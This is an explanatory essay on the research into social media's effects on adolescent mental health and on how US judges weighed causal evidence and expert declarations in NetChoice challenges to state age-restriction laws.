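Murthy cited two randomised trials, in which people were assigned at random to cut back on social media or not, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In a small trial, college-aged participants who limited themselves to 30 minutes a day for three weeks became less depressed, and those who had been most depressed improved by more than 35 percent. In a larger trial, from 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being improved, by about 25 to 40 percent of the typical effect of psychological treatments such as self-help or group therapy. Neither trial studied minors, as the participants in the second were young and older adults.

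The same economist later helped run a much bigger experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. All were at least 18 and used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the others $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of the same study. Before and after, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

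The emotional state of people who quit Facebook for the full six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than that of the comparison group, enough to move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations, which no longer met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they corrected for testing many outcomes. They report that the average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, so quitting Facebook had roughly a fifth of that effect.

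Instagram's effect seemed to be concentrated among women aged 18 to 24, the participants closest in age to the girls that state laws cover. But the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. When people search many subgroups after the fact, some will show an effect by chance, so a new trial is needed to confirm this result.

Phone data helped explain why the effects were small. People who quit Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who quit Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if someone spent the time offline. It also can't show what happens when a whole class or town quits together, since each participant's friends mostly stayed online. The Facebook rollout affected whole campuses, and its effect on severe depression (0.07 standard deviations) was close to the four-week trial's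 effect on feeling depressed (0.09). The similarity hints that a person's own use matters more than other people's, but the two studies differed in so many ways that Braghieri and colleagues advised caution about the comparison.

Allcott and colleagues also applied ordinary correlational methods to their own participants and compared the estimates with their experimental results. The correlational estimates were wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. NetChoice can use this finding to challenge the states' surveys, but it applies equally to surveys that find no harm.

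### Who holds the data

In his advisory, Murthy complained that technology companies had not shared enough data or been transparent enough for researchers to understand the full effect of social media. Researchers had such access in the 2020 election experiment, for which Meta drew a random sample of its users, invited them through their feeds and deactivated their accounts. According to Allcott and colleagues, no earlier experiment on quitting social media had used a platform's internal data.

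Under the terms, the academics took no payment from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But several Meta employees were co-authors, and the project existed only because the company agreed to it. The experiment included nobody under 18. It ended in November 2020, and the paper on users' emotional state came out in April 2025.

Researchers can get some data without the companies' help, for example by asking teenagers to install an app that logs their phone use. The log shows how long someone spent on Instagram but not necessarily what Instagram chose to show them, and harmful content is one of Murthy's two concerns. A state can also demand a company's internal documents during discovery, a stage of a lawsuit, but the parties in the Ohio case agreed to skip it.

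States have to prove harm, but the companies hold some of the best evidence. That evidence may not help the states, because internal data could just as well show that most teenagers are unharmed, or that a small group suffers a great deal of harm.

### Benefits and mixed findings

The advisory also has a section on benefits, which the states quote less often. In a survey Murthy cited, 80 percent of adolescents said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, 71 percent said it gave them a place to show their creative side, and 67 percent said it made them feel they had people to support them through tough times. He noted that online support can be especially important for young people who face hostility elsewhere, including gay and transgender teenagers. Like most of the evidence of harm, this is self-reported and does not establish causation. It still matters to the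 legal question because a parental-consent law takes away the benefits along with the harms, and a teenager with unsympathetic parents may be the least likely to get consent.

In December 2023, seven months after the advisory, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review, *Social Media and Adolescent Health*. The National Academies are private institutions that advise the US government on science. Their committee found that social media could both harm and benefit adolescents, but concluded that the research did not support the claim that it causes changes in their health across the whole population. This conclusion doesn't rule out serious harm to some teenagers, which a population-wide average can hide. The committee called for industry standards and better access to data for researchers.

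Reviews that combine many studies have tended to find small average effects. In 2022, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found almost no overall association between social media use and well-being. People who used social media more tended to be slightly more depressed and anxious but also slightly better connected to others, and these differences roughly cancelled out.

More recent reviews have not settled the dispute. *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders*, a 2025 review of research on adolescents and young adults, reports significant correlations with depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. It draws on studies of groups as varied as Pakistani university students who used social media at night and Nigerian adolescents who spent more than ten hours a day on WhatsApp. More correlational studies can make an association more certain, but they can't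 provide evidence of cause if they share the same weakness.

### The dispute between Haidt, Twenge and their critics

Researchers broadly agree that young Americans' mental health has worsened. The number of people aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018, according to figures that Braghieri and colleagues cite. The psychologist Jean Twenge has argued since 2017 that smartphones and social media are a main reason, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt brought that argument to a wide audience in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). They point out that the decline began in the early 2010s, as teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones, was steeper among girls, who use social media more, and happened in several countries at once. Haidt also argues that experiments on individuals may miss the benefits of everyone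 quitting together, because a teenager who quits alone is cut off from friends.

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. The link was about as strong as the one between eating potatoes and well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that the analysis had combined social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. They also objected that it had adjusted for factors that social media might itself influence, as in the bullying example above.

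They also pointed out that a doubled risk and a tiny share of explained variation can describe the same data. In the table above, heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed, but knowing whether a teenager is a heavy user explains only about 1.4 percent of the variation in depression, because most teenagers in both groups are not depressed. When one side calls an association large and the other calls it trivial, they may agree on the numbers, and neither description shows causation.

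Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he described and had mostly found no effects, small effects or mixed results. She argued that when studies did find links over time, they often suggested that young people who already had problems used social media more or differently. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (2025), which Orben co-wrote, later compared British adolescents who had a diagnosable condition with those who did not, and found that those with a condition reported spending more time on social media. This finding fits both Odgers's explanation and Haidt's, since the researchers surveyed the teenagers only once.

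Haidt answered that the case no longer rested on correlations, because experiments had also found harm. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who had earlier questioned the research on violent video games, tested that claim in a 2024 review of 27 experiments. He calculated that reducing social media use had an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his research partner Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had combined trials lasting about a day with trials lasting several weeks. They argued that people in the short trials may feel worse because they miss their phones, while the longer trials tended to show improvement.

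Regrouping studies once the results are known is risky, since it is easy to find a grouping that supports one's view. But the six-week 2020 election experiment followed a plan that its researchers had registered in advance, and it found an improvement of 0.060 among Facebook users. That is slightly smaller than Ferguson's average. The main difference is that the experiment was large enough to distinguish a small effect from chance. Ferguson also objects that people who give up social media know they have done so and may report feeling better because they expect to. That objection is harder to answer. Allcott and colleagues tried to limit the problem but could not rule it out.

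The experiments make it hard to maintain that social media has no effect on adults' self-reported mood. But an effect of 0.06 standard deviations is far too small to account for the decline that Haidt and Twenge want to explain. On a somewhat different index, young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. To explain a decline that large, social media would have to affect teenagers much more than adults, or whole groups much more than individuals. Both are possible, and no large trial has tested either in minors.

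In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to assess 26 claims to find out where experts agreed. Nearly all accepted that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries, and that heavy use of smartphones and social media is associated with attention problems and signs of addiction. They also accepted that heavy use may be associated with body dissatisfaction in girls. Most of these statements describe associations. The experts considered the evidence for age restrictions preliminary.

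### Early results from Australia's under-16 ban

Australia has since begun to supply evidence about age restrictions. On December 10, 2025, it became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts. Platforms that fail to keep them off face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and a parent or carer of each for over two years. Stanford University's Social Media Lab is the lead academic partner in the study.

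eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on the first three months, using data from before the ban and from March 2026. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52 to 42 percent, according to FBC News, with clear declines on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Most children who already had accounts either kept them or made new ones. More than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media, Black Country Radio's *Most Australian teens still on social media despite landmark ban* reported. That is possible partly because some services, such as YouTube, let people watch without logging in.

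Australian children kept their accounts despite the under-16 ban in large part because of the platforms' age checks. About half of the children who kept their accounts said nobody had checked their age, according to Politis' *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban*. Others had accounts that listed them as 16 or older, or passed a check that misjudged their age. More than 65 percent of children said the ban had made no difference to their lives. Use of messaging services and gaming platforms rose, much as adults who quit Instagram moved to other apps.

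There was also little sign that the ban had affected online abuse. Michael West Media's *'A bit messy'* (2026) reported in June that complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse had not clearly fallen in the ban's first six months and helpline calls were largely unchanged. Complaints are an imperfect measure because publicity about the ban could have encouraged more children to report abuse even if there was less of it.

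None of this shows whether keeping children off social media would improve their mental health, since most of them were still using it. But it is relevant to whether such a law works, which a state has to show even under *Turner*. A state could argue that Australia's problem was weak enforcement in the early months and that its own law would be better enforced, but it would need evidence for that too.

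eSafety itself said that three months was too soon to judge the ban's long-term goals. Its later reports will cover mental health, exposure to online harm and family relationships. Interpreting those results will be difficult, because the ban began across the whole country on the same day. The researchers can compare children before and after, but they have no group of Australian under-16s whom the ban did not cover, as the later colleges provided in the Facebook study.

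## Why did some courts find the proof of causation too weak?

Trial judges have raised two objections to the states' evidence that people often confuse with each other. One is that the state has not shown that social media harms minors. The other is that, even if social media does harm them, the state has not shown that the feature or website its law regulates causes the harm.

Suppose an experiment finds that teenagers who give up Instagram for two months become less depressed. That would be good evidence that the app as a whole affects their mood, but it would not help much in defending a law that only bans autoplay. The teenagers might feel better for other reasons, such as seeing fewer pictures of other people's bodies or getting fewer messages from strangers. To test autoplay, researchers would have to switch it off for a randomly chosen half of users and change nothing else.

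Judges in Utah, Ohio and California each found gaps of this kind. But the three states had filed different evidence, and causation mattered more in some of the rulings than in others.

### Utah: one advisory and one declaration

Utah passed a social media law in 2023, repealed it after NetChoice and a group of residents sued, and partly replaced it in March 2024. The new law let minors open accounts without a parent's consent. It required platforms to identify minors with at least 95 percent accuracy and give them strict privacy settings that minors could not change unless a parent agreed. Platforms also had to turn off autoplay, push notifications and infinite scrolling on minors' accounts.

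In *NetChoice, LLC v. Reyes* (2024), Chief Judge Robert Shelby of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah blocked the state's entire law. He applied strict scrutiny because the law covered only sites where users "interact socially", which he saw as a distinction based on subject matter. Utah therefore had to identify an actual problem, as *Brown* requires. Shelby concluded that the state had not shown a "clear, causal relationship" between minors' social media use and poor mental health.

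Utah had filed only one report on the subject, the Surgeon General's advisory, which it cited to link social media to depression, anxiety, eating disorders, poor sleep and several other problems. Shelby thought the advisory was much more nuanced. He quoted Murthy's warning about a profound risk of harm, but also Murthy's statements that nobody had yet done robust independent safety analyses and that social media could both benefit and harm children. Shelby treated the uncertainty that had led Murthy to urge caution as a gap in the state's proof.

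The state's other evidence on mental health was a declaration by the psychologist Jean Twenge. She described many studies, but Utah did not file them, so Shelby could not assess their methods or results. He noted that most of them appeared to show only correlation. Others offered evidence of causation, including an experiment in which young people assigned to cut their social media use to an hour a day became more confident about their appearance. But Shelby said the causal evidence concerned only certain groups, such as teenage girls, or certain problems, such as body image.

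That answer is less convincing than the rest of his analysis. Harm to teenage girls is harm to minors, and a product can be dangerous without injuring everyone who uses it. The narrow evidence is a better reason to doubt whether the law needed to cover every minor. Shelby also did not discuss the advisory's strongest causal research, the study of Facebook's spread across colleges and the two trials in which people cut back on social media. Those studies might not have changed the result, because they did not focus on minors, but they offered more than correlations.

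Utah's statute contained findings that addictive features affect minors' sleep and schoolwork and that heavy use has been linked to anxiety and depression. But the state gave the court none of the evidence that legislators had considered. Shelby called this telling, because in the second *Turner* case the Supreme Court had relied on the evidence before Congress. Utah might therefore have lost under intermediate scrutiny too.

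Shelby then assumed that Utah had proved an actual problem and asked whether the law would help. The state had compared autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications to additives in nicotine products. He found no evidence that making minors press "play", tap "next" or log in for updates would improve their mental health or meaningfully reduce the time they spent on social media.

Later research suggests he was right to ask. In the 2020 election experiment, even quitting Facebook altogether improved adults' emotional state only slightly. Removing autoplay alone would presumably do less. Teenagers may be more sensitive to these features than adults, but Utah had no evidence of that either.

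Utah also had to explain why the same features were dangerous on social media but acceptable elsewhere. NetChoice pointed out that a teenager could still get a notification about a favourite team from ESPN but not an identical one from X, and could let videos play automatically on Hulu but not on YouTube. The state replied that the danger came from combining these features with users' posts and interactions. Shelby found no evidence for that. Utah had cited Twenge's statement that social media is linked to worse sleep more than television or gaming is, but the state had not compared social media with news sites or search engines, which also use these features.

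The law was also too broad, because it covered Dreamwidth, a small publishing and social networking site that doesn't use endless scrolling or push notifications and doesn't promote itself to minors. Evidence that those features are addictive could not justify regulating a site that lacks them.

### Ohio: correlation, and thousands of websites

Ohio's law requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account. It covers websites that target children or that children can reasonably be expected to use, if users can interact, create profiles, list their contacts and post. Judge Algenon Marbley ruled against the law in 2024 and 2025, but relied on causation only in the 2025 ruling.

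In his February 2024 ruling, Marbley applied strict scrutiny, partly because the law favoured some subjects over others. It exempted sites where people review products, for example, but apparently not sites where they review books or films. Ohio had filed the Surgeon General's advisory, and Marbley did not dispute its account of the risks. He wrote that protecting children from such harms "very well may be" a compelling interest.

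The law failed because Marbley thought it was "a breathtakingly blunt instrument". It barred children from everything on a covered site unless a parent consented, and once a parent did, it required no one to protect them from any specific danger, including the harmful posts and excessive use that Murthy had warned about. Stronger studies would not have answered either criticism.

Marbley also noted that Ohio blamed features such as infinite scroll, but its law covered sites without infinite scroll if users could make profiles, connect and post. He raised this to decide whether the law was content-based, not to criticize the evidence, but Shelby found the same weakness in Utah's treatment of Dreamwidth.

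By April 2025, both sides had asked for a final judgment on an agreed set of exhibits. Several of the exhibits had little to do with mental health. Ohio Attorney General (2025), the state's brief on appeal, cites a study estimating that six platforms earned about $11 billion a year from advertising to young people, and a survey on whether people read terms of service. On children's well-being, it relies mainly on the advisory and on a study by Amy Orben, which it cites as evidence of a negative relationship between social media use and life satisfaction among children under 16.

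This time Marbley criticised the research. He compared Ohio's record to California's in *Brown*, where nearly all of the research was "based on correlation, not evidence of causation". He accepted that extensive social media use "has been linked to" higher rates of depression, anxiety and loneliness among young people, but not that the link proved causation. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Court Permanently Enjoins Ohio's Segregate-and-Suppress/Parental Consent Law* that the ruling borrows heavily from the 2024 opinion.

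Marbley also objected that Ohio's law covered thousands of websites, and the state had not shown that the full range harmed minors enough to justify restricting their access. His examples of covered sites included Goodreads, SoundCloud, Substack, Yelp and LinkedIn. Even conclusive proof that Instagram makes teenagers depressed would be weak evidence that Goodreads, where people discuss books, does the same. A state can reduce this problem by covering fewer services, as Florida did.

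MediaPost's *Judge Permanently Blocks Ohio Social Media Law* accurately reported Judge Marbley's finding that the state had failed to prove that platforms harmed teenagers, but this was not his only ground. He also repeated that the state's approach was untargeted, though its interest might well be compelling, so Ohio would probably have lost in his court even with better studies. The Sixth Circuit reversed him in June 2026 on the same exhibits, and its lead opinion cited some experiments as well as correlational research.

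### California: testing each provision

The first and most detailed ruling came on September 18, 2023, when Beth Labson Freeman, a federal trial judge in California, blocked the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. The act was modelled on a 2020 British code and covered far more than social media. It regulated how businesses designed online services that people under 18 were likely to use, and how those businesses handled children's data.

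Freeman concluded that the law would probably fail both strict scrutiny and a more lenient test, as National Law Review's *Federal Judge Blocks the California Age-Appropriate Design Code* reported. She applied the more lenient test, a form of intermediate scrutiny that courts use for commercial speech such as advertising. California had to show that the harms were real and that each restriction would materially reduce them without burdening much more speech than necessary. She accepted that the state had a substantial interest in children's health and well-being, so the question was whether the evidence connected that interest to each provision.

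The state's main expert on children was Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who studies how they use digital media. She said in her declaration that a product's design shapes the risks to children and that companies tend to remove a dangerous feature only after it has done harm. Her example was a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which Snapchat dropped after it was linked to reckless driving by teenagers.

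California relied on this evidence to defend a requirement that businesses assess the risks of a new feature before offering it to children. Freeman found that the evidence did not match the requirement, because Radesky had blamed product design, while the assessment had to identify risks arising from a company's data practices. Freeman also objected that the law required companies to write a plan to reduce the risks but not to carry it out. The first criticism is open to question, because the statute also required companies to consider whether a product's design could harm children. The second is harder to answer, because a company could write the plan and still offer teenagers a feature like the speed filter.

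Another provision, intended to improve children's privacy, required businesses to estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Freeman thought it would probably reduce children's privacy, because companies would ask users, including children, for more personal information to estimate their ages.

Freeman's clearest finding on causation concerned "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. The law barred companies from using them to get children to give up more personal information than necessary or forgo privacy protections. Radesky's examples included notifications that call a child back to a game and games that move players on to the next level automatically. Serge Egelman, a privacy researcher who also testified for the state, described countdown timers and subscriptions that are easier to start than to cancel. California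 had to show that such designs harm children as well as pressure them, but Freeman held that many of the examples had no causal connection to any harm the state had identified.

California therefore lost under a more lenient standard than Utah or Ohio faced, although the judge accepted that children's well-being was a good enough reason to legislate. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a state needs evidence about the specific things it regulates.

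An appeals court upheld Freeman's ruling only for the risk assessments and the provisions it could not separate from them, according to Cleland (2026), a declaration by NetChoice's general counsel in a later round of the case. Freeman's findings on age estimation and dark patterns now serve mainly as an example of how closely a judge may examine the evidence.

### The states' reply

Ohio argued in its brief that children cannot wait for researchers to finish, and quoted Murthy's remark that they "don't have the luxury of waiting years" to learn the full extent of the damage. Legislatures often restrict a product before anyone has run a controlled experiment on it. Some experiments would be unethical, such as assigning people to smoke for 20 years or 12-year-olds to spend five hours a day on Instagram. If states always needed experimental proof, they could not have passed many public-health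 laws.

This is a good argument against demanding experiments, but observational evidence can be much stronger than what these states had. In 1964, the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, relying heavily on studies that compared smokers with non-smokers. The average male smoker had roughly nine to ten times the risk. Only an enormous hidden difference between smokers and non-smokers could have explained that without causation. A doubled risk of depression is far easier to explain that way, as the bullying example showed.

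The law also treats cigarettes and social media differently. Selling cigarettes is not speech, so a state needs only a rational basis to restrict sales, and a court will not require it to prove causation. A strict rule about evidence in First Amendment cases would therefore not invalidate most public-health laws.

Other states argued that the evidence already showed causation. In the Florida Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae Florida, 30 States, and the District of Columbia* (2025), filed in support of Ohio's appeal, they called social media use "a causal factor" in young people's worsening mental health. They cited a 411 percent increase in emergency-room admissions for self-harm among girls aged 10 to 14 between 2010 and 2022, and the doubled risk that Riehm and colleagues found among heavy users. But the admissions figure does not identify the cause of the increase, and the doubled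 risk has other possible explanations.

The same states also complained that platforms hold the evidence and won't share it. They cited a former Facebook employee who said that executives hid research about the network's risks. They also cited reports that Meta's researchers found that Instagram harmed the body image of nearly a third of the teenage girls who used it. Leaked TikTok documents were more relevant to the second objection, because they concerned particular features. According to the brief, TikTok knew that features designed to keep young people on the app gave them a constant urge to reopen it, and had concluded that its tools for limiting screen time had little effect.

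Shelby had found that Utah lacked this kind of evidence. But the states were quoting news reports about the TikTok documents, and they filed their brief four months after Marbley's final ruling. The documents were also less definite about mental health than about compulsive use. In the passage the states quoted, compulsive use "correlates with" problems such as increased anxiety. Marbley had found the same weakness in Ohio's research, which showed correlation rather than causation.

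The companies' control of the data puts states in a difficult position. Under *Brown*, a state bears the risk of uncertainty, and the Court did not say whether that should change when the industry holds the evidence that could resolve the uncertainty. A platform could run the autoplay experiment described above far more easily than a state could, but it has little reason to publish a result that would help regulators.

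Still, secrecy does not explain all the gaps in these cases. Ohio had agreed to skip discovery, and Utah could have filed, without any platform's permission, the studies that Twenge had described.

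## How did judges weigh the expert declarations?

Scientific opinion reaches judges in these cases mainly through declarations such as the one Twenge wrote for Utah, and the expert usually never appears in court. Georgia, Virginia and Louisiana each relied on an expert who said that social media harms minors. None of the three judges weighed that expert against a rival or cited a scientist who said the opposite.

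### What the judge has to go on

Because preliminary injunctions must be decided quickly, judges usually rely on less formal procedures and less complete evidence than they would at trial, as the Supreme Court explained in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981). They can therefore consider material that might not be admissible later, such as a secondhand account of research. The Court also said that findings at this stage do not bind the judge at trial.

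States can have little time to prepare expert evidence once they are sued. In Georgia, NetChoice sued on May 1, 2025, and the state responded on May 16 with two expert declarations. Lawyers argued the motion on June 3, and the judge ruled on June 26, five days before the law was due to take effect. In 15 days a state can find an expert to summarise existing studies, but it can't run a new study or obtain a platform's internal research. Georgia complained that NetChoice had waited about a year after the law passed before suing, but the state had that same year to prepare its evidence.

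Opposing lawyers rarely get to question an expert before the judge rules, so usually nobody asks how the expert chose the studies or what the expert left out. In Louisiana, however, NetChoice's lawyers did question the state's main expert, and her answers became some of their strongest evidence.

Because the state bears the burden of proof, NetChoice can win without an expert of its own by showing that the state's evidence is insufficient.

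### Georgia's psychiatrist

Georgia's expert on harm was Kristopher Kaliebe, a professor at the University of South Florida and a board-certified child and adolescent psychiatrist. He wrote that the link between social media and poor mental health "appears to be causal". He also cited the doubled risk that Riehm and colleagues found among heavy users.

In *NetChoice v. Carr*, Judge Amy Totenberg of the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia neither accepted nor rejected Kaliebe's claim about causation. She quoted his opinion as something the state "represents". She took the danger seriously and wrote of the "established detriments" of social media, but she saw no need to examine those detriments closely, because the law burdened so much speech and fitted its purpose so badly that even a serious state interest could not justify it.

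The NetChoice witnesses she cited were its general counsel, a YouTube policy director and a co-owner of Dreamwidth, the small publishing site that also featured in the Utah case. They testified about how the law would affect websites and their users. The YouTube director said the law's vague standard would push companies towards checking government identification. Dreamwidth's co-owner said many of its users depend on anonymity, including Russian and Chinese activists, and disabled people who fear that insurers or employers might use their posts against them.

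Totenberg relied on this testimony when she described the burden on speech. These witnesses had a stake in the outcome. Their predictions were also as untested as Kaliebe's opinion, because the hearing consisted of lawyers' arguments.

Georgia's other expert, Tony Allen, runs an organisation that certifies age-checking systems. His evidence probably helped NetChoice more than it helped the state. Georgia's lawyer told Totenberg that platforms would not have to ask for government identification, but Allen's declaration listed driving licences, passports, credit reports and bank records among the ways to verify someone's age. Totenberg cited the declaration in concluding that the law would require platforms to collect identification or give them a strong reason to.

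The Eleventh Circuit later ruled for Georgia, but because of gaps in NetChoice's facial challenge.

### Virginia's paediatrician

Virginia relied on a declaration from Melissa Nelson, vice chair of the State Board of Health, who practised as a paediatrician for nearly 20 years and now treats young people with behavioural and mental health problems. She said that children's brains are especially responsive to rewards from their peers, and that features such as likes, notifications and infinite scroll take advantage of this. She also said that too much exposure can change the parts of the brain that control impulses and emotions, and that it contributes significantly to anxiety, depression and self-harm.

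In *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), Judge Patricia Giles of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia repeated these claims as facts. She noted that NetChoice did not challenge the declaration's accuracy. NetChoice also conceded that Virginia had an interest in protecting children, and Giles found that interest compelling, citing Nelson.

None of the three experts was better received, but Giles was accepting evidence that nobody had disputed. The one brain study she quoted reported an association between habitually checking social media and later brain development. A scientist for NetChoice might have pointed out that children whose brains were already developing differently may check social media more. Giles also relied on the state's brief for the Surgeon General's position, whereas Judge Shelby in Utah had read the advisory itself and used its caveats against the state.

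NetChoice didn't rebut Nelson's declaration, but this did little harm to its case because Judge Giles blocked the Virginia law anyway. Giles cited Nelson on addiction and brain development, but cited nothing from her to support setting the daily limit at one hour. Since the limit applied separately to each service, a child could still spend five hours a day across five apps.

One of Virginia's scientific arguments worked against it. The state said medical studies supported the legislature's view that binge-watching the cartoon *Bluey* is less worrying than "doomscrolling on Instagram". Giles took this as a sign that lawmakers preferred content chosen by a company to content posted by users, which was one of her reasons for applying strict scrutiny. States can hardly avoid this problem, because *Brown* requires them to explain why they restrict one medium and not others, and an explanation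 based on what people watch or read can make the law look content-based.

Giles also brought in research of her own, citing a World Health Organization page and a review article on gaming disorder without attributing either to a witness. She reasoned that if Virginia was worried about addiction, it made little sense to exempt online games. The science in her ruling thus supported the state's claim that there was a problem, but also NetChoice's argument that the law was not a sensible response to it.

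### Louisiana's experts, and the one NetChoice withdrew

Louisiana agreed not to enforce its law until December 19, 2025, which gave both sides time to exchange documents and take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. Both sides then asked for a final judgment. The judge cancelled a hearing because neither side planned to call witnesses. He therefore decided this case on written evidence too, but with a fuller record.

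The state's experts were Twenge, on mental health, and Allen, on age checks. NetChoice's only expert was Anthony Bean. In August 2025 the state told the court that his report contained quotations and citations invented by artificial intelligence. Twenge had tried and failed to find the quotations in the sources. NetChoice withdrew Bean, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Pulls Expert After Allegations of AI Fabrications* (2025). NetChoice said that he had accidentally sent its lawyers the wrong version of his declaration and that the underlying sources were real. It also opposed the state's request for sanctions, arguing that a conversation between the lawyers would have resolved the matter (Mealey's, *NetChoice Opposes Sanctions Over AI Allegations In Withdrawn Expert Report*, 2025).

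Louisiana argued that because NetChoice had no expert, it could no longer dispute Twenge's conclusion that social media is "a causal factor in the youth mental health crisis". Judge John deGravelles of the US District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana disagreed in *NetChoice v. Murrill* (2025). He knew of no rule requiring NetChoice to hire an expert, and held that it could still challenge the methods and conclusions of the state's expert.

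NetChoice made three main criticisms of Twenge, and deGravelles found all of them troubling:

- She could not give an agreed definition of "social media" or "mental health". The studies she cited used different definitions, which makes it hard to combine their results or apply them to every platform the law covered, from Instagram to the neighbourhood network Nextdoor.
- She had no formal criteria for deciding which studies to include. Researchers who review a field normally set such rules in advance, so that they can't simply choose the studies that agree with them.
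- Her studies showed only correlation.

The first two are serious problems for anyone who claims to summarise a field. The third is more surprising, because Twenge's declaration in Utah had described at least one experiment. DeGravelles cited NetChoice's brief for this criticism and did not discuss any individual study. Twenge had also applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. DeGravelles did not discuss NetChoice's criticism of how she had applied them.

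Judge deGravelles wrote that Louisiana had "not established a causal relationship" between social media and harm to minors' health. But he concluded that the law would fail even if the state had proved causation, and he called its experts' testimony "in no way dispositive". Under the law, a teenager without a parent's consent could not get homework help on Reddit, while one with consent could see almost anything there.

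Judge deGravelles probably needed a ground other than causation because a judge may not weigh the evidence or decide which witnesses to believe at summary judgment. If the case had depended on causation, Twenge's sworn opinion might have been enough to require a trial, provided it was admissible. NetChoice had asked him to exclude her testimony as unreliable, but he never decided that request because his ruling made it moot.

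Louisiana appealed. In its *Opening Brief* (2026), the state asked for oral argument on whether NetChoice could sue for its members, how to test a law for vagueness, and what level of scrutiny applied after *Paxton*, but not on whether Twenge had proved causation.

### How often did scientists face each other?

Ohio belongs in the same comparison, because the two sides there agreed to use no experts at all.

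| Case | State's expert on harm | NetChoice's expert on harm | What the trial judge did with the claim of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Kristopher Kaliebe, psychiatrist | None cited | Set it aside |
| Virginia | Melissa Nelson, paediatrician | None cited | Accepted it without a challenge |
| Louisiana | Jean Twenge, psychologist | Anthony Bean, withdrawn | Called it unproved, but would have blocked the law anyway |
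| Ohio | None | None | Called it unproved |

No judge in these four cases had to choose between two scientists. The Sixth Circuit later reversed the trial judge in the Ohio case, *NetChoice, LLC v. David Yost*, and instructed the trial court to enter judgment for the state.

Because NetChoice doesn't carry the burden of proof, it makes sense for it to argue that the law would be invalid even if the state were right about the science. This is safer than offering its own scientist, who would have to face questions about the studies that do find harm. A dispute between experts might also persuade a judge that the case needs a trial. The drawback is that an appeals court more willing to defer to a legislature may find that the state's evidence of harm is almost the only evidence in the record.

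NetChoice did file a scientific rebuttal in California when it asked in November 2024 for a new injunction against the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. It was a declaration from Christopher Ferguson, the psychologist who had questioned the experiments on quitting social media. In *Declaration of Christopher Ferguson in Support of Plaintiff NetChoice's Renewed Motion*, Ferguson (2024), who worked without pay, compared the concern about social media to earlier panics over comic books, rap and Dungeons & Dragons.

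He disputed some of the evidence that states still use. He argued that the rise in hospital visits for self-harm mainly reflects changes in how hospitals recorded them. If so, the 411 percent increase that Florida and 30 other states later cited in the Ohio appeal would greatly overstate the rise in self-harm. He preferred suicide figures, which are harder to distort. Suicides among teenage girls rose during the 2010s, but so did suicides among middle-aged adults, who use the new technology less.

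Ferguson's alternative explanations are weaker. He suggested that births to unmarried mothers and income inequality might account for the rise in youth suicide, and charted national figures for teenage girls' suicides alongside births to unmarried mothers from 2001 to 2020. The chart shows only a correlation, like much of the states' evidence, although he said that the links to both factors survived further statistical tests. He also noted that some groups of adult men die by suicide at three to five times the rate of teenage girls, but that difference in levels doesn't explain why the girls' rate rose.

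Other challengers have also used sceptical research. Ferguson gave declarations for plaintiffs in separate Utah and Texas lawsuits. In the Utah suit, *Declaration of Adam Sieff* (Sieff, 2024) included Candice Odgers's review of *The Anxious Generation* and a study of Facebook's spread and well-being in 72 countries.

California has used scientists repeatedly. To defend its law on addictive feeds, it filed a declaration from Jenny Radesky, the paediatrician who had testified in the design-code case (Radesky (2026), in *Declaration of Jenny S. Radesky, M.D., in Support of Defendant's Opposition*). It also asked an epidemiologist whether there was a scientific basis to believe the law "may help protect children" (Feder (2026), in *Kenneth Feder Declaration in Support of Bonta*). A yes would help the state under *Turner* but might not be enough under *Brown*.

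### Similar science in the injury cases

Families and school districts have separately sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat for damages, arguing that they designed their platforms negligently. The experts matter much more in these cases, because the plaintiffs must show that the platforms caused their injuries.

The first major ruling on the experts came from a California state court on September 22, 2025. The companies had asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude eleven of the plaintiffs' experts, including Twenge, from testifying on whether social media can cause harm. They accused the experts of cherry-picking studies, reading too much into the data and ignoring other explanations. Kuhl let ten of the eleven testify, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025).

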